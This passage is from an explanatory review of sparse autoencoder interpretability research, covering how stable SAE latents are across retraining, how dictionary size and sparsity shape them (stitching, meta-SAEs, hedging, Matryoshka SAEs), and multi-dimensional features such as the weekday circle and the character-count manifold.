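| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, a feedforward layer | 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,000 | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,000 | Mean similarity 0.80 |

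The rows use different measures, so they are not directly comparable, but agreement is far above chance and far from complete in all of them. Dictionary size explains some of the differences, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. They also found less overlap when they allowed more latents to be active at once.

Agreement also depends on how long the SAEs train. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at ICML 2026, compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between two runs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

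Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and approached 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the directions have settled.

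Still, more training may not remove all the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Researchers disagree about which sparsity rule gives the most consistent dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same at about 60 active latents, with 81% of latents stable for ReLU and 52% for TopK, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). But Song and colleagues got the most consistent dictionaries from TopK and BatchTopK. They tuned each design for consistency and averaged over all latents, and their ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly. The models and layers also differed, so the set-ups may explain the conflict as much as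 the rules do.

### Which latents recur

Latents that fire often are more likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, mean similarity between latents and their partners was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents were in all nine of their SAEs and the rarest in only one, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

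Shared latents are also easier to describe on average, although many unshared ones have good descriptions. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful, and a latent with a good description may not recur in another run.

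Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents tended to respond to broader patterns. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of descriptions of stable ones. Removing stable latents also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their weaker activity. The unstable part of a dictionary seems to consist largely of latents with little individual effect.

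### Methods for more stable dictionaries

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency a goal and report it routinely. If every training run produces different latents, researchers have to describe them all again each time and can't easily check claims about any particular one. Some researchers reply that a decomposition can be useful without being unique, or that circuits made of many latents matter more than the latents themselves. Song and colleagues answer that a useful decomposition is worth more if it is stable, and that circuits built from unstable latents are hard to verify.

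Several methods increase agreement between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at 1, which leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ. It reports more similar dictionaries for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2. Gerasimov and colleagues' method requires training several SAEs first. They pooled the latents of these SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

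Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead require each decoder direction to lie in the convex hull of real activations, which means it is a weighted average of them. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they use 32,000 cluster centres. They also allow small deviations from the averages. On the image model DINOv2, the method raised the mean similarity between runs from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance stayed at about 89%.

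They also tested whether the more stable latents were better. In artificial collages of known objects, the best latent for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 81% for TopK. For the image model ConvNeXt, they compared the dictionaries with the directions that the model's final layer uses to tell classes apart. In the largest dictionary, the average similarity between each class direction and its nearest dictionary direction was up to 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK. This is better evidence than stability alone, because the network itself uses the class directions. But the higher similarity may partly reflect the method's design, since an average of activations from images of one class is likely to resemble that class's direction.

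Part of the stability may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each dictionary begins as a copy of the first cluster centres on a list. Two runs that use the same list therefore start with identical directions, whereas two ordinary SAEs start with unrelated ones.

### Different directions for the same content

Two dictionaries can contain different directions and still span the same subspace of activation space. For example, if many features lie in a single plane, any two latents at right angles in that plane span it, so two training runs may produce different pairs.

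Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They let 80 features point anywhere and confined the other 20 to one plane. When they trained TopK SAEs with different seeds, latents for the 80 unconfined features reappeared almost every time, but latents for the 20 confined features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still found the region that contained the 20 features.

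In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a narrower region than the stable ones, and this region was much the same in every run. By one measure, they effectively used 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. That is still a large region, and even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of typical directions. There were also about five times as many stable latents, and a larger set of directions tends to fill a space more evenly. The result fits the idea of shared content, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

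A conclusion about the network can hold even when the dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* reports that its measure of how many latents carry a causal effect was stable across networks trained with different seeds, even though the SAE directions were not.

Dictionaries can also differ between runs when they have more latents than the data has features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The 80 latents that best matched the features had a mean similarity of 0.95 to them, but the mean similarity between two dictionaries was only 0.77. The second figure includes the 80 extra latents, which had no features of their own to match, so a low score between runs doesn't show that an SAE missed the features.

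### What agreement between runs would show

If two runs agree, their shared directions do not depend on whatever differed between the runs, but they may still depend on anything the runs had in common. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions every time, whether or not they are meaningful. Two SAEs with frozen random decoders would also agree perfectly if they started from the same random directions.

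Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

Two SAEs can also agree because they share training data and an objective, which are harder to vary than the seed. About 60% of the latents in Nanda's SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. A second SAE with a different seed found that direction with a similarity of 0.96. Nanda guessed that it reflected something true about the network, but could not work out what it meant. A commenter suggested that latents with nothing useful to represent move towards whichever direction lets them fire least often. Both SAEs would then find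 the same direction because they shared the same data and penalty, even if the network never used it. Nanda found this explanation persuasive, though nobody had tested it.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, however, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had descriptions that scored well. Stability across retraining therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones in a way that the scores Heap and colleagues examined did not. Because both tests used the same SAE objective, the drop is also evidence that much of the agreement on the trained GPT-2 comes from structure the network learned.

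The contrast may partly reflect dictionary size. If latents in a random network mostly detect single tokens, 16,384 latents cannot cover GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different runs may cover different ones. With a larger dictionary, a greater share of the random network's latents might recur across runs.

The structure a network learns may not consist of the variables it computes with. In the model that draws animals, a "giraffe" latent would probably appear in every run because the distribution of the activations privileges its direction, even though the drawing layers never compute with it.

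## How the dictionary changes with its size and sparsity

A dictionary could be stable across seeds and still depend on the researcher's choice of how many latents it has and how many may be active at once. For example, every training run at one size might find the same "giraffe" latent, but a smaller dictionary might not have room for it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic. Comparisons between seeds test uniqueness. A set of units is complete if it covers everything the network represents, and atomic if no unit in it divides into simpler ones.

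### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which means inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. This requires no retraining because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. Suppose an activation contains a property at strength 1. If the smaller SAE has no latent for the property, the missing part adds 1 to its squared error, and inserting a latent for it removes that error. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs the property, the inserted latent adds it a second time and raises the error from 0 to 1.

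There are too many combinations of latents to try them all, so Leask and colleagues used the similarity between decoder directions as a shortcut:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
2. If the similarity is below a threshold, classify the latent as novel and insert it.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, classify it as a reconstruction latent, and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE that is similar enough.
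4. For each group of linked latents, remove the members from the smaller SAE and insert the members from the larger one.

They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and the same sparsity penalty. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They set the similarity threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2, because inserting a latent below it on its own tended to lower the error, while inserting one above it tended to raise the error. The threshold for Gemma was 0.4.

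Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Inserting all the novel latents into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the similarity threshold, so differences between training runs cannot explain most of the novel latents.

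The error kept falling as the dictionaries grew:

| Latents | Active latents per token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 latents upwards, the number of active latents barely changes, so the improvement comes from having more directions to choose from. The last doubling still cut the error by 6%. The lower error does not by itself show that the smaller dictionaries lack features, since a latent for blue squares also improves the reconstruction when only a few latents can be active. The insertion experiment is better evidence, because inserting a latent that only repeats what the smaller SAE already reconstructs should increase the error.

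The count of 657 may still be too high. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions in equal parts has a similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the latent would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary contained all three directions.

Swapping groups of reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents. Leask and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the swaps also reduced the error. Some groups showed ordinary feature splitting. In others, a single latent in the larger SAE was similar to several in the smaller one, which suggests that it combines them.

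### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE to see whether latents in large dictionaries divide into simpler parts. They call the new SAE a meta-SAE and its hidden units meta-latents. For example, a dictionary with a latent for every combination of three colours and three shapes has nine decoder directions. If the colour directions are perpendicular to the shape directions, each decoder direction is an equal mix of one colour and one shape, such as 0.71 × blue + 0.71 × square for blue squares. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents, one for each colour and each shape, could reconstruct all nine directions from two meta-latents each.

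A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents reconstructed the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, using an average of four meta-latents for each. It explained 55% of the directions' variance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, so the dictionary's directions share a lot of structure.

Many of the decompositions make sense. The one for the Albert Einstein latent included meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system latent included meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents,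 compared with 20% for random guessing. But the test was fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random latents. It rarely required GPT-4o-mini to distinguish between similar latents, such as ones for Einstein and Max Planck, who were both famous German scientists.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports their view that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of the latents found in small ones.

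### Whether a composite latent can be a real unit

The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, so the part it missed of a typical direction is about two-thirds as long as the direction itself (√0.45 ≈ 0.67). If the network has a feature for Einstein, that feature's direction could lie in this remainder. The latent would then be an impure copy of the Einstein feature, combined with "scientist" and "German" just as absorption combines "labrador" with "dog". The decomposition is therefore compatible with the network having an Einstein feature.

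The network can also use a latent as a single unit even if the latent's direction divides completely into simpler ones. Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires when an activation's projection onto the blue-square diagonal exceeds 1.2. A blue square gives 1.41, while a blue circle or a red square gives 0.71, so the neuron responds to the combination but to neither property alone. Anyone explaining this neuron would want the combined direction. If the later neurons instead responded to "blue" and "square" separately, the combined latent would be a product of the SAE's training. A meta-SAE cannot distinguish these cases because it is trained only on the decoder directions.

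The parts that a meta-SAE finds may not be atomic either. A meta-SAE is also an SAE with a chosen size and sparsity, so a larger one might use narrower parts. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers ask for atomic, unique and complete units without first saying what the units are for. They call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it without dividing it further. On this definition, "Einstein" could be atomic in an explanation of how a model recalls who developed relativity, but not in an explanation of how it works out that someone was German. The right number of latents therefore depends on the level of detail of the explanation. A dictionary with too few latents must omit or merge concepts, and one with too many must contain unused or duplicate latents.

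The animal-drawing model suggests that a network's computation can determine which units are atomic, regardless of what a researcher wants to explain. In that model, "giraffe" divides into the fifty numbers that the drawing layers use. To find such units, researchers would have to study how later layers use the activations, which neither stitching nor a meta-SAE does.

### Correlated features in small dictionaries

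*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a smaller dictionary to avoid composite latents causes a different problem, called feature hedging. When two correlated features have only one latent between them, the latent mixes them to reduce the reconstruction error.

They demonstrated it with two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent, which mainly learned the more common feature:

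| How often feature 2 occurs with feature 1 | How often it occurs without feature 1 | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| 20% | Never | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The SAE's constant b explains this pattern. When feature 1 is absent, b can supply the average amount of feature 2. When feature 1 is present and the latent fires, it can correct that amount. The best correction is roughly the difference between the first two columns, which is zero in the first row, positive in the next two and negative in the last. A higher L1 penalty does not help in the second and fourth rows, because the mixing there does not make the latent fire more often.

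The second row is a strict hierarchy, like dogs and labradors, and would lead to absorption if the dictionary had room for both latents. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as dictionaries shrink. Hedging also requires only a correlation between features, which is much more common in language than a strict hierarchy.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continuing to train both the extended SAE and the original. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, hedging was greatest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents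 or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the direction for style sheets.

### The wrong number of active latents

The sparsity setting can cause similar mixing even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* gives an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active at a time. If the latents match the features, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. Changing the first latent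 to a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2 lowers the error to about 0.15. Using one latent for feature 1 and one along the diagonal would eliminate the error, but this would be absorption.

The paper also proves a general version for a simplified SAE with no constants. If some inputs have more active features than the number of latents the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Tilting a latent slightly towards a feature that the SAE often leaves out recovers part of that feature. The benefit is proportional to the tilt, while the harm on other inputs is proportional to its square, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The proof implies mixing even for independent features, but in the paper's experiments only correlated features mixed. The trained SAEs had constants, which may explain the difference.

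In a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, 11 features were active on an average input. SAEs with 11 active latents recovered the features. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with 18, many latents were still correct. At 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so they would have rejected the correct dictionary here.

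Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so the paper proposes an indirect measure, the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, which should be higher when latents mix in the same features. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest when L0 was correct. For layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the measure suggests about 200 to 250 active latents, and probes that use a few latents also worked best in about that range. Most of the public SAEs the paper surveyed had fewer than 100 active latents. The newer Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope collections also stay below 200, but they cover other models, whose best L0 may differ.

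The estimate is rough because on some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0. It is better for ruling out very low settings than for finding the best one. There may be no single best setting. At 750 active latents, some latents in the Gemma SAE seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, perhaps because different latents need different thresholds. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the paper's SAEs had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and the latents were still partly mixed at that setting.

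A higher L0 makes an SAE harder to use. Zhang and Wang require that few units be active per input because people cannot make sense of an explanation with a thousand terms. An L0 of 200 may separate the features better than an L0 of 40, but it leaves five times as many latents to read for each token.

### Several levels of detail in one dictionary

The nested subsets of a Matryoshka SAE are meant to keep general latents and specific ones in the same dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a series of increasing sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, and trained one SAE to minimise the sum

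‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …,

where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first m₁ latents only, x̂₂ is the reconstruction from the first m₂, and the last term uses the whole dictionary.

This discourages absorption. Suppose again that a labrador is (1, 1) and any other dog is (1, 0), and that the smallest level has only a "dog" latent along (1, 0). If this latent fires on a labrador, the squared error at that level is 1. If it doesn't fire and a more specific latent represents the labrador instead, the squared error is 2 at the smallest level, which doesn't include the specific latent.

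In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general one that still fired on both names.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using five levels. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at 40 active latents per token. The last row comes from a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents and about 32 active.

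| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first-letter latents | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both designs, and training took about 50% longer for the Matryoshka SAEs. On models trained to play chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant properties of the board, the Matryoshka design had no clear advantage and did slightly worse with many active latents. But it matched the true features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, where many features formed hierarchies. The benefit may therefore depend on how many of the network's features form hierarchies.

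The smallest levels are also narrow SAEs, so they hedge. With the dogs above, the first latent reduces the error at its own level by tilting towards (1, 1). Chanin and colleagues therefore say the design trades absorption for hedging. Hedging adds part of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues made these effects roughly cancel in an artificial example by giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2, reducing the weight by about a quarter at each step down in size improved several scores compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But they found that one weight per level cannot always balance the effects for every feature.

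Researchers still have to choose the number of levels, their sizes and their weights. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, using ten levels instead of five slightly reduced absorption but lowered interpretability scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested loss does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Choosing a size for the task

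Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or try SAEs of several sizes and use the one that suits the task. Their tests give no general rule for choosing a size. When they used single latents to detect properties of texts in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied between datasets.

This is sensible advice for anyone using an SAE as a tool, but accepting it seems to mean giving up the claim that the directions are privileged. If "Einstein" is a single unit in one dictionary and a combination of units in another, and a researcher chooses between the dictionaries based on the task, then the researcher is singling out the direction.

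Some latents fit the view that a dictionary's size only determines which of the network's features we see, without changing those features. Leask and colleagues show a pair from their two smallest dictionaries with a similarity of 0.99, which fire on the same inputs and promote similar tokens. But hedging changes latents' directions as the dictionary grows, and under the 0.7 threshold, two latents count as counterparts even if they are 45 degrees apart. The view therefore holds better for individual latents than for whole dictionaries. If a latent keeps nearly the same direction over a wide range of sizes and sparsity settings, neither choice explains that direction.

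## Concepts that do not fit on a single direction

A larger dictionary may split a latent, and a smaller one may merge it with others, but each latent is still a single direction. If a network represents a concept in a way that takes two or more directions to read, no dictionary size will give that concept its own latent. The days of the week are the standard example.

### The days of the week on a circle

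Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1.

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the first axis alone, Tuesday has the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. The two axes together distinguish all seven days. Some single directions, including the second axis, give each day a different value but put the days out of order. On the second axis, Monday falls between Thursday and Friday.

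Calculating with days also requires both axes. To find the day two days later, the network can rotate the circle by 2/7 of a full turn, which is the same linear map for every day. The first axis alone is not enough, because Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on it, but the days two days later, Thursday and Tuesday, are at −0.90 and 0.62.

Any two features together span two dimensions, so we need a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. They give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of independent parts, and a separate direction for each breed of dog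 as an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

The circle of days cannot be split into two independent parts, because a first coordinate of −0.90 rules out a second coordinate of 0.97, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. It is also far from a set of exclusive parts, since no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. One is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which is zero if the parts are independent. The other is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band, which is high if the parts exclude each other.

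They also revise the superposition hypothesis by giving each feature a small subspace:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

The columns of Vᵢ are the axes of feature i's subspace, and fᵢ lists the feature's coordinates on those axes. The activation is still a sum, and a linear map can still read the coordinates, so the revision drops only the linear representation hypothesis's claim that each feature is one-dimensional.

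### Finding circles in groups of latents

An SAE could represent the circle with four latents along the half-axes, but the L1 penalty would then average 1.27 per day. With one latent for each day it is 1. This is the same preference that would eventually give an unlimited dictionary one latent per ray. A two-dimensional feature should therefore appear in a dictionary as a family of latents with similar directions. Engels and colleagues searched for such families as follows:

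1. Group latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct activations from the latents of one group only, ignoring tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Plot the principal components of these partial reconstructions, or compute the two measures above.

In SAEs for GPT-2, three groups of features arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. SAEs for Mistral 7B had similar groups for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active. The GPT-2 groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two measures.

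Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles by giving them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B did about as well on days and better on months. GPT-2 got almost none right, even though it has the circles.

The researchers then fitted a plane in which the activations for the starting day formed a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that token. When they moved the activation to other points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

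They repeated the test in layer 8 of Mistral with the plane they had found by grouping SAE latents. They scored each intervention by how far the original answer stayed ahead of the new one, so lower is better. The SAE's plane scored −2.01, and a plane fitted directly to that layer's activations scored −2.58. But when they used both planes on layer 6, the SAE's plane scored −2.32 and the fitted one scored 0.03. The SAE's plane evidently captured something that the two layers share, even though the SAE was given no labels identifying the days.

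Moving an activation from one day's position to another's would also work if the model had seven separate day features that happened to lie in one plane. The order of the days is better evidence of a single circular variable, as is a test in which Mistral placed phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" closer to Monday and "very late on Tuesday" closer to Wednesday.

### A curve for counting characters

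Some quantities take many more than seven values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In this literature, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface that may bend through more dimensions than it has itself.

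When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing an activation's position in the subspace with the position for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

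Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction is inadequate for representing counts. If the counts were evenly spaced along one direction, the value for 150 would be 150 times the value for 1, and the gap between neighbouring counts would be tiny compared with the value for 150. A curve through several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the counts at a similar distance from the origin.

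The other reason is that the model compares the character count with the line's width by taking dot products. If the line has 45 characters and both values are plain numbers, the product is 45 × 50 = 2,250 for a width of 50 and 45 × 80 = 3,600 for a width of 80, so it is larger for the line with more room left. With curves, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a width slightly above it. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full. The model uses several such heads with different offsets to estimate how many characters remain.

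A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, had a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten of which followed the character count. One fired when the line had about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two latents were active, and their relative strength gave the position between them. A reconstruction from these ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions.

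Researchers say that such latents tile the curve. A label like "35 to 55 characters since the last line break" would be accurate for one of the ten latents, and the other nine could be labeled just as accurately. But we couldn't learn from any single label that the latents lie in order along a curve, or even from all ten that an attention head rotates it. A replication on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found latents whose activation rises and falls with position, and reported that automated labels often missed even their role in counting.

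### Capture, shattering and dilution

Tiling is one of several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish three:

- In **capture**, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same latents fire at every point on it.
- In **shattering**, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents.
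- In **dilution**, neighbouring parts share some latents, but no small group covers the whole.

They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few latents were active, captured them best with about four, and diluted them with more. The sparsity setting a researcher chooses therefore helps determine which kind of representation appears.

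Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences that varied in one respect, such as a person's age, a temperature, a colour or a year, and the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's output smoothly. They trained five kinds of SAE, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka versions, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then counted how many latents were needed to reconstruct each manifold. The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions that the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution.

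Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account published in May 2026, gives examples of latents on these manifolds. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label accurately describes its own part of the curve.

In most of the SAEs, some latents for years carried information about the decade, while others fired on years with a particular final digit. A latent for years ending in 7 does not cover a single stretch of the timeline. The model may therefore represent the final digit as well as the date. If so, one smooth curve is too simple a description of how it represents years.

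Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why retrained SAEs disagree. If a variable moves continuously and evenly around a circle, seven latents can tile it equally well from any starting angle, so different runs could divide the circle at different points. This is consistent with the artificial test by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which latents for features confined to a plane seldom reappeared. But Gurnee and colleagues found their character-count latents in dictionaries of several sizes, though some split further by line width, so not every tiling is arbitrary. A curve with two ends and uneven spacing may allow fewer equally good tilings than a circle.

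### Why the arrangement of directions matters

Under the superposition hypothesis, the total overlap between feature directions matters, but it should not matter which pairs of features overlap. In 2024 Jake Mendel, then at Apollo Research, argued that the hypothesis leaves out much of what an activation space contains.

His argument uses a hypothetical test of understanding. Suppose we had an SAE with no reconstruction error and an exact description of what each latent responds to and when it fires. We give a colleague these descriptions, and the colleague builds a new activation space by assigning each latent a random, nearly perpendicular direction. The descriptions hold in both spaces, but in the new one the days of the week no longer lie in order around a circle, so a later layer could not find the day after tomorrow by rotating today's representation. We could also send the colleague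 the decoder matrix, but that would only add a large table of numbers without explaining them.

Mendel thought such structure was common. On maps that place latents with similar directions near each other, related latents cluster together, and the narrow latents produced by feature splitting lie close to the broad one they replace. If the descriptions covered everything important, these maps should look random.

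One reply is to add the overlaps between all pairs of directions to the description. These overlaps determine the whole arrangement except for a rotation of the space. But as a commenter on the argument pointed out, the list of overlaps then contains nearly all the structure that needed explaining.

The SAE itself produces part of the arrangement of decoder directions. Absorption tilts a "labrador" latent towards "dog", and some encoders push latents that fire together towards right angles. A map of these directions therefore reflects both the SAE and the network. The weekday circle is stronger evidence about the network because it also appears in principal components of the raw activations.

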